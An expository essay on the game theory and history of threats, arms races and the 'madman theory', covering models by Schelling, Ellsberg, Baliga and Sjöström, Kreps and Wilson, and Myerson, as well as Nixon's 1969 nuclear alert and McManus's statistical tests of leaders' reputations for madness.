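Each of Schelling's two sides knows exactly what the other wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops this assumption, and a very small doubt can then be enough. Two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Almost all players would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if they were sure the other would. A few have such low costs that they arm whatever the other does.

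These few are rational, since arming serves them best, but to an opponent they are no different from a crazy type.

The doubt spreads through players who are nearly indifferent between arming and staying unarmed. Suppose a player who stays unarmed while the other arms loses 20, and a player who arms while the other stays unarmed gains 0.1 before costs. Each player's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The 1 percent of players with costs below 0.1 always arm.

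A player with a cost of 0.2 would prefer that neither side armed. But a 1 percent chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 0.2, and arming might also bring the small gain, so this player arms. Everyone with a cost below about 0.3 does the same, which raises the chance of meeting an armed opponent to 3 percent. Players with costs up to 0.7 then arm too. The share that arms rises from 1 percent to 3, 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 percent.

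Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition describes when a small doubt is enough to make everyone arm. Let F(c) be the share of players whose cost of arming is c or less, and let d be the loss from staying unarmed against an armed opponent. The condition is that F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c. This means that if everyone with a lower cost arms, a player with cost c expects to lose at least as much by staying unarmed as by arming. If the condition holds, everyone arms in the only equilibrium, however small the share of players certain to arm, provided it is not zero.

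The condition fails if players with low costs are too rare. Suppose 1 percent of players always arm and everyone else has a cost above 7. An expected loss of 0.2 is too small to make any of them arm, so arming does not spread. Baliga and Sjöström show that arming also fails to spread when each player is nearly certain of the other's costs, or when one side's preferences are common knowledge. A small doubt about whether the other player always arms is therefore dangerous only when players are also very uncertain about how reluctant others are to arm.

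### What talk can achieve

Baliga and Sjöström then let the players send each other messages before they choose. These messages are cheap talk, meaning they are free and non-binding. They seem unlikely to help, because every player wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. If players with low costs called themselves hawks and everyone else called themselves doves, the arms race would still be certain.

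A less obvious arrangement works, in which players with the lowest costs and those with high costs say "dove", while those in between say "hawk". If two hawks meet, neither arms. If a hawk meets a dove, both arm. If two doves meet, those with high costs stay unarmed and those with the lowest costs arm.

The players with the lowest costs intend to arm and want an unarmed opponent, so they pose as doves. Those with high costs say "dove" to avoid the arms race that follows when a hawk meets a dove. The players in between care most about doing the same as their opponent, and they say "hawk" to learn what the opponent will do. This stops fear from spreading, because the players who would have armed next are no longer among the doves.

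Under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, with the numbers used above, about 7 percent of players are in the lowest group, 11 percent are among the hawks and 81 percent are in the high-cost group. Both sides stay unarmed about 68 percent of the time if they can talk, and never if they cannot. With talks, both arm 21 percent of the time, and in the remaining 12 percent a false dove arms against a sincere one. As the players who always arm become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls toward zero.

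Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of the three kinds of message, though the examples don't test the model. They treat Winston Churchill's proposal of a naval holiday to Germany as sincere and Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as a false dove's message. Their example of a hawkish message is Ronald Reagan's talk of an evil empire, which did not prevent later arms control agreements.

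The result shows that talk can prevent the arms race, but not that it will, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. Even in the equilibrium where talk helps, sincere doves sometimes face an armed opponent, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that any arrangement of cheap talk that avoids this leaves the arms race certain. Talk also does not solve the problem of false alarms, and it does not help when striking first is so advantageous that each side would attack an opponent it believed to be peaceful.

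### How much depends on the assumptions

Acharya and Grillo's crazy type behaves in a fixed way, which makes retaliation against it disastrous. They note that it need not always choose the most aggressive move, as long as it does so with high enough probability. In the short game, suppose that w is 1.1 and that a crazy A answers retaliation with total war only half the time, accepting an armistice otherwise. The chance of war then falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a crazy A chose total war less than 9 percent of the time, B would retaliate even if it knew A was crazy, and a rational A would gain nothing by mimicking the crazy type. A rational leader therefore has more to gain from imitating a leader who is bound to a course of action than one who is merely overconfident.

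B must also be able to satisfy the crazy type. In the full model, B does better by meeting a crazy A's demand than by fighting to an armistice. If the demand were so high that B preferred the armistice, B would never concede, and a rational A would have no reason to mimic the crazy type. Acharya and Grillo also leave out a crazy type that makes a new demand each time B concedes. B would have less reason to concede to such an opponent, so mimicking it would probably benefit a rational A less.

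All of these models assume that both sides know how large the doubt is. Schelling assumes this deliberately, to avoid specifying what each side guesses about the probability, what it thinks the other guesses, and so on. Mistakes about the size of the doubt can matter more than the doubt itself. In the short game, suppose B thinks there is a 1 percent chance that A is crazy, but A believes B puts the chance at 10 percent. A rational A then expects B to surrender and always attacks. B, unaware of A's mistake, retaliates about 91 percent of the time, so nearly every dispute ends in war.

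In the arms race example, players must also reason through six steps before the fear reaches everyone. If all players stopped after two steps, about 7 percent would arm. People who reason less thoroughly than the theory requires could therefore be safer.

Finally, the models allow few moves. In the short game, B cannot make an offer before it surrenders or retaliates. In the full model it can, and its offers settle most attacks in the numerical example. The payoffs in the two games differ too much to compare the results directly. Longer play might also help a country learn what its opponent is like. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how early decisions about arming reveal a state's intentions. Models of longer bargaining often predict delay.

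But more moves also give an irrational opponent more chances to attack. In another version of Schelling's model, the two sides take turns choosing whether to attack or wait, and each may attack irrationally at any turn. With his payoffs, a side should attack immediately if the other is more likely than not to attack irrationally at some later turn. A 1 percent chance per turn adds up to more than an even chance over 69 turns, so a doubt too small to matter in a single crisis could matter in a long rivalry.

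## The view that acting irrational pays

In Acharya and Grillo's short game, a rational country that mimics a crazy one usually ends up no better off than if it had kept the peace. Strategists had argued since the late 1950s that seeming irrational helps, and economists later proved that it can help a player who meets many opponents one after another, or one who bargains with someone known to be rational.

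### Threats that cost too much to carry out

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst of nuclear strategy, gave a series of public lectures on coercion in Boston. One was later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), which treats a threat as a game. The victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the answer or punishes the victim. Punishment usually hurts the threatener too, and after a refusal it comes too late to change the victim's mind, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg saw four ways to make the threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, or leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do. The fourth way is to appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

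He devoted another lecture in the series to the political uses of madness. The political scientist McManus summarizes it in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. A blackmailer threatens another state with war unless it meets his demand. When war would be very costly, he is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad", which can mean two things. He may be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks there is at least a 1 percent chance that he will take any given action. Or he may be predictable but have preferences that nobody would expect, such as indifference to the costs of war or a refusal to accept less than total victory.

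Even a 1 percent chance that a blackmailer would start a war can be enough to make the victim comply. Suppose that complying means a loss of 1 for the victim and war means a loss of 200. A 1 percent chance of war is then an average loss of 2, so the victim should comply. If war meant a loss of only 10, the chance would have to be above 10 percent. The destructiveness of nuclear war makes a sane leader's threat hard to believe, but it also means that a blackmailer doesn't have to seem as mad. The calculation assumes that complying removes the risk, which is less obvious with an opponent who might do anything.

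According to McManus, Ellsberg later wrote that he had never thought the strategy remotely advisable. He told her that he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave.

### Rationality as a handicap

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions Ellsberg's lectures and makes a more general argument. He treats rationality as several abilities, such as hearing a message, calculating correctly, holding consistent aims and controlling one's agents. A party can lack any of them, and in some conflicts having these abilities is a "strategic disability".

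Lacking some of the abilities of a rational actor can protect a party from threats. An extortionist gets nothing from a victim who cannot understand the demand, or whose assets a court has impounded. Schelling points out that England once treated buying off pirates on its coast as a grave offense. The secret ballot offers similar protection, since nobody has a reason to intimidate a voter who cannot prove how he voted.

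Lacking an ability can also make a party's own threats more effective. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then seems unable to weigh the injury against $10, and the householder cannot count on him to back down. If he could plainly make that comparison, the householder could safely refuse.

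Schelling connects this to a difficulty in all bargaining. Whatever one side demands within the range of acceptable deals, both sides know it would take less rather than walk away, so neither has a natural place to stop conceding. A side that visibly cannot retreat settles the bargaining in its own favor, because the other can then only accept its demand or go without a deal.

Schelling had several reservations. The advantage exists only in certain circumstances, and a party gains nothing by giving up its flexibility if the other side doesn't notice. Deterrence also depends on a target rational enough to hear the threat, understand it and control itself. The greatest danger is that both sides bind themselves. Schelling imagines a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely final. If buyer and seller meet in person, whoever says it first wins. If they bargain by letter,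 each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and there is no sale. Even if only one party binds itself, it may demand more than the other can concede.

### The chain-store paradox

Ellsberg and Schelling argued mostly from examples. To prove that a reputation for irrational aggression is worth building, theorists had to overcome the objection from backward induction, which seems to show that nobody could build one. The economist Reinhard Selten published the classic example of this problem in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store earns 5 and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival enters and the store shares the market, each earns 2. If the rival enters and the store starts a price war, each earns 0.

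If the store is rational, fighting the first few entrants will not frighten off the rest. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters whatever happened earlier. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All 20 rivals enter, and the store earns 40 instead of the 100 it would have earned by keeping them out. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the store's place he would fight anyway.

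In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the chain-store paradox by dropping the assumption that rivals are certain the store is rational. Rivals might instead see a small chance, say 1 percent, that the store is a crazy type that starts a price war against every entrant.

Let b be the probability of a price war at which a rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. With Selten's payoffs, b is 0.5, because an even chance of 2 or 0 from entering is worth the same as a certain 1 from staying out. In the last town, only a crazy store would fight, so the rival there stays out if he thinks the probability that the store is crazy is above b.

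In the town before it, let p be the rivals' belief that the store is crazy. If p is above b, a rational store would fight here, since a price war would protect the last town. If p is below b, a rational store can neither always fight nor always share. If it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway. If it always shared, a price war would convince the last rival that the store was crazy, so fighting would be well worth its cost. In equilibrium, the store fights just often enough for a price war to raise the belief to b. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is p divided by the total chance of a price war, so that chance must be p/b. A rival stays out if p/b is greater than b, that is, if p is greater than b².

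With three towns left, a price war has to raise the belief to b², so the total chance of a price war is p/b² and the rival stays out if p is above b³. With n towns left, the threshold is bⁿ. When b is 0.5, the threshold is 50 percent with one town left and halves with each additional town, falling to 1.6 percent with six and 0.8 percent with seven. A 1 percent doubt is therefore enough to keep the rival out with seven towns left, but not with six.

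The first 14 rivals therefore stay out. The fifteenth enters and faces a 32 percent chance of a price war. If there is one, the probability that rivals assign to the store being crazy rises to 3.1 percent, and it doubles with each further price war until it reaches 50 percent.

A rational store earns 70 from the first 14 towns. In the other six, it is indifferent between fighting and sharing whenever it has to choose, so it expects to earn 12, the same as from sharing. Its total is 82, about twice what it would earn if the rivals were sure it was rational. The whole gain from mimicking comes from the first 14 towns, where the rivals' fear of a price war prevents one.

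Much smaller doubts are enough if there are more towns. With a doubt of one in a million, only the last 19 towns are open to rivals, so a chain with branches in 100 towns would keep rivals out of the first 81.

### Patience and short-lived opponents

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalized this result in 1989. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, call their paper decisive. The theorem concerns a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. The player's Stackelberg payoff is the most he could earn by publicly committing to one course of action in advance. If he is patient enough, he can get approximately this payoff or better in any equilibrium, as long as his opponents give some positive probability to his being a type that is really committed to that course. They may also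 think he could be one of many other types.

The proof bounds the number of times opponents can be wrong. A rival of the chain store enters only if he thinks the probability of a price war is no more than 50 percent. If the store then fights, the probability rivals assign to its being crazy at least doubles, because a crazy store was certain to fight. If that probability starts at 1 percent, six price wars raise it to at least 64 percent, and the next rival stays out. A store that always fights meets at most six entrants in any equilibrium. If the prior probability that the store is crazy is μ, and rivals enter only when they think the probability of a price war is no more than b, the number of entrants cannot exceed log μ/log b.

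A rational store can always choose to fight every entrant, so its expected profit must be at least what fighting would earn. Suppose the series of towns is endless and the store values profit in each town at δ times profit in the one before. In the worst case, the six entrants come first, and the store's weighted average profit is 5δ⁶ per town. This is 4.7 out of a possible 5 when δ is 0.99, and 2.7 when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.8, the guaranteed profit is only 1.3, which is no use as a guarantee because the store could get 2 by sharing.

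The guarantee is much weaker against a single opponent who stays in the game, even one who is far less patient. Abreu and Pearce explain that such an opponent cannot simply choose her best response to what the player seems committed to doing today, because she does not know which type he is. The player may be a vindictive type who would punish her later for giving way. She may also fear that once she gives way, he will reveal that he is rational and they will settle into an arrangement that is worse for her. A shopkeeper who makes one decision about one town has neither worry. If both players are equally patient, reputation often does not determine the outcome at all.

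### A bargainer who may insist on a fixed share

A reputation for irrationality does help against a long-term opponent if the two are bargaining over a deal that ends the matter. In 1991 the economist Roger Myerson studied two parties dividing a fixed sum, one of whom may be an insistent type that always demands the same share and never accepts less. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B thinks there is a small chance that A will never accept less than $65, while nobody doubts that B is rational. Myerson found that if the parties can make offers in quick succession, a rational A gets nearly $65 almost at once, however small that chance is.

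Waiting costs B money, so B holds out only if there is a reasonable chance that A will soon settle for less. Each time A does not, B becomes more convinced that A is insistent, and eventually B would be sure enough to pay. But a rational A who can see that moment coming will not settle for less just before it, so B gains nothing by waiting through the last stretch and should pay at its start. The same reasoning rules out waiting through the stretch before that, and so on back to the beginning of the talks.

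Offers have to come quickly because A would otherwise accept a discount to avoid delay. If each round of talks reduces the value of the prize by 5 percent and A is certain of getting $65 in the next round, A will take $61.75 now. If the reduction is only 0.1 percent, A will give up just six or seven cents.

How much A gains from the reputation depends on how much B thinks A might insist on getting. A does better if B suspects A of insisting on $80 than if B suspects A of insisting on $65, and the reputation doesn't help A if the suspected amount is $40.

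### When the conditions hold

These results explain why mimicking helps in some models and not in others. The chain store profits because a single price war can influence many later rivals, while the attacker in the short game has only one opponent to influence. The later rivals must also be able to see what happened. If each knew only about his own town, a rational store would have no reason to fight, every rival would put the chance of a price war at 1 percent, and all 20 would enter. Even where everyone can observe the past, a shop with a bad name may get no chance to build a better one, because if no one buys from it, no one finds out how it treats its customers.

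The rivals must also have had some doubt from the start, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

The outcome changes most when both sides have doubts about each other. If both A and B may be insistent, B also has a reason to hold out in the hope that A will give in. Abreu and Pearce describe the result as a war of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give in loses.

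These conditions fit a large company facing small competitors better than they fit two nuclear powers. Rival powers usually face the same opponent for decades, have few crises to learn from, and are each unsure whether the other is rational. The theorems therefore give limited support to Ellsberg's blackmailer, who faces one victim in one crisis. His threat works if the victim already thinks he is mad enough to carry it out, but the theorems do not show that he could create that belief by acting mad.

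### Pretending to be mad and being mad

Schelling doubted that pretending to be irrational works as well as being irrational. He wrote that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that it is generally easier to prove something true than something false. The chain store example can be used to measure the difference. The table shows what the store expects to earn across all 20 towns, counting a price war as 0 even for a store that likes fighting.

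| The store | What the rivals believe | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | It is certainly rational | 40 |
| Rational | There is a 1% chance that it is crazy | 82 |
| Crazy | There is a 1% chance that it is crazy | 81 |
| Crazy | It is certainly crazy | 100 |

When the rivals have the same doubt about both stores, the irrational store earns slightly less than the rational one, because it fights in the last town if a rival enters there, while a rational store would share. Being irrational is therefore no better than pretending to be, as long as nobody can tell the difference. The advantage of really being unable to back down is that the store may be able to prove it, which would earn it another 18 or 19.

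Schelling advises anyone who wants others to believe a claim to make it true. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he will refuse, and the seller can verify this by reading the contract. The buyer is still rational, but the bet gives him reason to hold out as firmly as an obstinate man would.

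The seller can try to get around the scheme by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would get nothing. Unless the third party is hard to reach, the bet only changes who has to negotiate.

A negotiator may not know whether he is bluffing. Schelling describes a buyer who feels resolved not to go above a certain price because he is convinced that the seller will give in. If the seller does, the buyer can say afterwards that he wasn't bluffing, although he may never have known what he would have done if the seller had refused.

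### Preferences that others can see

A party can also be immovable because of what it wants. In 2007 the economists Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel studied players who pursue something other than maximizing their own material payoff. They found that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every kind of departure from this goal, some degree of departure makes a player materially better off if the other players can see it.

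Suppose two countries, A and B, fish the same waters, and each boat earns 12 minus the total number of boats. If both countries maximize their earnings, each sends 4 boats and earns 16. Now suppose A is proud of its fleet and values every boat at 3 more than the boat earns. If B knows this, it expects A to send a large fleet, so it sends only 3 boats, while A sends 6. Each boat then earns 3, so B earns 9 and A earns 18, which is more than A would earn if both countries cared only about earnings.

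If B does not know about A's pride, it sends 4 boats as before, A sends 5.5 on average, and A earns only 13.75. The benefit comes entirely from B's response, which is also why a little distortion nearly always helps. A loses almost nothing by sending slightly more boats than is best for it, and it gains more than that when B responds by sending fewer. If A overvalued each boat by only 1, its pride would lower its earnings by 0.25 if B did not know about it and raise them by 1.1 if B did.

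Under the theorem, the useful distortion depends on how the other side responds. In the fishing example, aggression helps A because B retreats when it expects A to push forward. Where the other side would answer force with force, as in an arms race that neither wants, the useful distortion may be a visible reluctance to fight. If both fishing countries are equally proud, each sends 5 boats and earns 10, much less than the 16 each would have earned if both were ordinary.

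Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel argue that evolution or competition would not eliminate a visible distortion, because it can be profitable. They find that it can survive even when others see it imperfectly. McManus cites a similar result from a bargaining model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff. In that model, evolution may favor "irrationally tough" types, who get better deals because they reject low offers even when fighting would be worse for them than accepting.

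### Hiring someone who cannot back down

A country with ordinary preferences can get some of the same benefit by delegating. A could give control of its fishing to an admiral who values each boat at 3 more than it earns. If B sees the appointment and believes it is final, B sends 3 boats and A earns 18.

However, A will want to overrule the admiral. Once B has sent only 3 boats, A would earn 20.25 by sending 4.5 boats, which is more than it would earn by sending 6. If B expects A to interfere, B has no reason to send fewer than 4 boats. A therefore has to make interference impossible, and B has to see this. That may be harder for a government that controls its admirals well.

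Schelling describes how an agent can hold a firmer bargaining position when nobody can change the agent's instructions in time. One example is a buyer whose board has authorized up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Another is American negotiators when a law limits what they can concede and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it.

The agent may also have interests of its own that make a threat more believable. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may not be believed, since the suit could cost him more than it is worth. His insurance company can make the same threat more convincingly because, like the chain store, it will face many more opponents and has to think of its reputation with them. A motorist who lets the company handle his claim benefits from that reputation in a dispute he expects to have only once.

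## The view that acting irrational backfires, and the record of leaders thought mad

Critics of the madman theory doubt that anyone would expect a leader who seems irrational to stop after getting what they demanded, as Ellsberg's blackmailer and the insistent bargainer in Myerson's model both do. They also doubt that most leaders could pretend convincingly to be irrational, or that their citizens would tolerate it.

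### What could go wrong

A threat works by making compliance safer than refusal. In the earlier example of Ellsberg's blackmailer, the victim loses 1 by complying and an average of 2 by refusing, because refusal carries a 1 percent chance of war. But suppose the blackmailer is so unstable that there is also a 0.6 percent chance he will attack a victim who complies. The average loss from complying then rises to 2.2, so the victim should refuse. As McManus argues, the looser the link between an opponent's behavior and the chance of attack, the less reason the opponent has to give in. Defenders of the strategy can answer that if a leader seems unstable only when others defy him, those who comply have little to fear.

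A leader who seems mad also has trouble making believable promises. In the $100 dispute, B would rather concede $65 and keep $35 than fight for an expected $30. But if B expects A to come back and demand 65 percent of the remaining $35, B expects conceding to leave it with only about $12, so it should fight now. Kydd and McManus found a similar effect in a 2017 model in which a state can attack even after the other side has met its demand. A state that loses little by fighting makes more believable threats, but its target is more reluctant to make concessions that would leave the target weaker in a later war. McManus accepts that a target may still comply to gain time. A leader can also reduce the fear of further demands by asking for one specific thing and showing no interest in anything else.

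A leader who feigns madness may frighten the other side into attacking first. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side does better to strike first once its suspicion passes a certain level. The leader has to frighten his opponent without pushing it past that level, which he may not know. The danger is smaller between nuclear powers that could retaliate after a surprise attack, because neither gains much by striking first. It is greater for a leader whose opponent could hope to overthrow him or destroy his forces.

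Acting irrational may also fail because nobody believes it. McManus cites the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Defenders of the strategy can argue, like Ellsberg, that opponents do not need to be completely convinced. McManus also cites Seanon Wong, who found that a usually stoic leader's anger can influence a crisis. Such a leader's outbursts are rare and therefore more informative.

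Finally, voters may not want a leader who seems mad, whatever he gains abroad. A defender could reply that losing support at home makes his madness more convincing, because a leader who was only pretending would hesitate to risk it. But his threats are less effective if foreign opponents expect voters to remove him soon.

### Four kinds of perceived madness

How serious these objections are depends on what opponents think is wrong with the leader. McManus builds on Ellsberg's distinction between unusual preferences and unpredictability. She separates leaders who seem to weigh consequences but have extreme preferences from leaders who sometimes act without weighing consequences. She also distinguishes madness limited to certain issues or circumstances from madness that affects everything a leader does. Together, these distinctions give four types, all defined by what opponents believe, whether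 or not the leader is really mad.

| | Extreme preferences | Acting without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Only on some issues or when provoked | Helps (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | May help (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| In general | Hurts (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Hurts (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

McManus expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help most. Opponents can be nearly certain that such a leader will fight if they refuse and leave them alone if they comply. An impulsive leader is less certain to carry out a threat. Suppose an opponent would lose 10 by complying and 50 in a war. It will give in to a leader who is sure to fight but defy one who has a 10 percent chance of losing his temper. General madness of either kind raises the problems of compliance and promises described above, and it gives opponents a reason to fight before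 the leader grows stronger.

The most useful type closely resembles the insistent bargainer. The leader with limitless ambitions is more like an opponent who makes a new demand after each concession, which Acharya and Grillo leave out of their model.

McManus illustrates the types with four historical cases. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had privately called him half mad, but reported after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". Chamberlain was certain that refusing would mean war. Hitler also assured him that this was his last territorial demand in Europe, and several British officials believed this or at least hoped it was true. Britain and France gave in. Hitler was willing to fight but misled them about the limits of his aims, so the case shows how much a frightening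 leader can gain by feigning restraint and is poor evidence that a sane leader gains by feigning madness.

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months before he would sign a treaty ending their military access to West Berlin. Western officials thought he regarded war as very costly, but many feared that he might start one in anger. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had described him in 1956 as often drunk and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. The British were worried enough to favor recognizing East Germany and negotiating new terms of access. President Eisenhower took the risk of war seriously but thought that backing down would gravely damage America's position. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959. His reputation thus influenced Britain but did not sway the United States, which cared more about Berlin.

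Saddam's reputation led his opponents to try to remove him. In 2002 British intelligence analysts described him as a rational calculator who took large risks and always wanted more power. McManus argues that this image contributed to the Bush administration's mistaken belief that he had an active program to build weapons of mass destruction, and to its belief that he could not be deterred from using them. If so, a promise of good behavior would have done little to reassure his opponents, who thought he would keep it only until he was stronger. She does not claim that this was the only cause of the Iraq War.

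McManus compares only one case of each type, so the differences in outcome could easily have other causes, such as how much each opponent cared about the issue. She presents the cases only as a first check on whether the theory is plausible. Her theory also sets aside uncertainty about which type a leader is, which is a serious omission for the type she expects to do best. Chamberlain's decision depended on whether Hitler's ambitions were limited, and he wrongly guessed that they were.

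### Nixon's nuclear alert

In 1959, Vice President Nixon and other Americans concluded that Khrushchev's volatility was an act. Ten years later, Nixon tried something similar. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry.

Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, use declassified documents to reconstruct Nixon's secret nuclear alert of 1969. On September 27, Nixon made a prearranged telephone call to his adviser Henry Kissinger while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that events in Vietnam could get out of control unless Moscow helped. Soon afterwards, he ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces.

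The alert began on October 13, when Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, stopped its training flights and put more aircraft on ground alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), required measures that the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening. According to a planning document in the National Security Archive (1969), the measures should also have a plausible explanation for the public. Later orders sent as many missile submarines as possible to sea and scheduled nuclear-armed bombers to fly circuits over eastern Alaska from October 26. American warships also maneuvered in the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. The Joint Chiefs ended the operation on October 30.

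Nixon's purpose is still disputed. On October 17, Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger had told him about signals around the world meant to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. Burr and Kimball conclude that Nixon hoped to worry Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to compromise. But *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. The historians also considered whether Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities during a border dispute. The diary favors the Vietnam explanation, since Haldeman wrote the entry during the alert, but a single secondhand remark doesn't rule out a second purpose.

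The Soviets noticed at least part of the activity. Burr and Kimball report that the Soviet navy observed the ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing that exercise. In a declassified assessment in the National Security Archive, American officials suggested that one Soviet move may have reflected interest in the grounding of American aircraft. They doubted that another was a response, because it came less than two hours after the bombers stopped training. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the CIA reported on October 27 that there was no sign of acute Soviet concern and no reflection of the alert in Soviet media or diplomacy. That was only a day after the armed flights were due to start, so the report is weak evidence about their effect. Kissinger had seen Dobrynin's request to meet Nixon as a possible breakthrough on Vietnam, but none followed.

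The Los Angeles Times, in *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, offered three possible explanations when the documents became public in 2002. The Soviets may not have noticed the alert, may not have cared, or may have had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon thought. Given the reports from the Gulf of Aden, it seems unlikely that the Soviets missed the whole operation, but they may not have seen the separate movements as one signal.

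The design of the alert made it difficult to understand. The measures were too mild to alarm anyone, so they did little to show that the president might do anything, and they didn't make clear which Soviet action would satisfy him. Historians who have read the classified files cannot settle whether the alert concerned Vietnam or China, so Soviet analysts could hardly have been sure either. The episode is good evidence that an adversary may not understand a signal meant to make a leader seem mad, but it doesn't show how the Soviets would have reacted if they had believed the signal.

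Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge Nixon's nuclear alert both ineffective and dangerous. A leader who wants to look out of control still needs tight control of his own forces, and Nixon did not have it. According to the paper, officials resisted or ignored some of his orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously and in ways that suited their own organizations, so the details of the alert reflected their interests as much as the president's strategy. The senior commanders did not know the alert's purpose and so could not adjust their actions to it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote afterwards that its success was hard to measure because its objectives were unknown.

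### A test on many leaders

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first test of the madman theory on a large number of cases. She measured each leader's reputation for madness by searching news reports for adjectives associated with it, then compared that reputation with what happened to the leader the following year. Some of her models use a continuous score, while others separate leaders with no reputation for madness from those with a slight or strong one. A strong reputation appears in about 0.5 percent of her observations and a slight one in 12 percent.

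She looked at two outcomes. The first was deterrence, measured by whether another state started a militarized dispute with the leader's country by threatening, displaying or using force. A dispute began in 0.7 percent of 62,384 observations, each covering one pair of leaders for up to a year. The second was success in a crisis, measured by whether the target of such a dispute responded with military action. Targets did so in 42 percent of 759 disputes. The models control for military strength, democracy, distance and each leader's recent record of starting disputes.

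A reputation for madness harms deterrence. A leader who would otherwise have a 0.7 percent chance of becoming a target has about a 1.1 percent chance with a slight reputation for madness and a 6 percent chance with a strong one. These figures, like those below, are rough conversions of the published coefficients for an otherwise average case. McManus puts the average effect of a slight reputation at 1.4 times the normal risk. Leaders with a strong reputation for resolve were not noticeably more likely to become targets, so being known as tough does not by itself explain the increase.

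In a crisis, the effect depends on military strength. McManus (2020) corrected an error in the measure of relative strength in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which substantially changed this part of the results. The table shows how the corrected chance that the target fights back varies with the share of the two countries' combined military capability held by the country that started the dispute.

| Reputation of the leader who started the dispute | Holds 20% of capabilities | Holds 80% of capabilities |
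|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| Slight | 15% | 39% |
| Strong | 38% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness therefore helps a leader whose country is weaker than its opponent, though the benefit is statistically clear only when the leader's country holds less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined capabilities. When the country is powerful, a strong reputation for madness makes its opponent more likely to resist. McManus explains this as a commitment problem, since the stronger the country is, the more its opponent has to fear from being attacked after giving way.

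But the leader of a weaker country, who gains from a reputation for madness in a crisis, is also more likely to become a target. If the opponent holds 80 percent of the two countries' combined capabilities, a slight reputation for madness raises the chance of the opponent starting a dispute from 0.7 percent to about 1.9 percent. McManus notes that this finding does not support her explanation, which predicts that madness does the most harm to strong countries. The overall benefit thus depends on whether the leader expects to make or receive more threats.

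### Does the reputation cause the conflict?

Conflict could also create a leader's reputation for madness. Journalists may call a leader mad because his country is already close to war, or because governments preparing to attack him describe him that way. Using the previous year's reputation only partly solves this problem, since many rivalries last for decades. The leaders who most influenced the results include Saddam, Slobodan Milosevic and Kim Jong-il, all of whom had long disputes with the United States.

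McManus's additional tests give the deterrence result fair support. When she compares only countries that have had a dispute in the past 15 years, the estimated effect of a strong reputation falls by about two fifths but remains clear. The effect also holds when she uses only non-U.S. news sources, excludes English-speaking Western countries, or averages a leader's reputation over five or ten years. Journalists' reactions to a single approaching war are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The tests cannot rule out that a leader became a target because of his actual conduct rather than because opponents believed he was mad.

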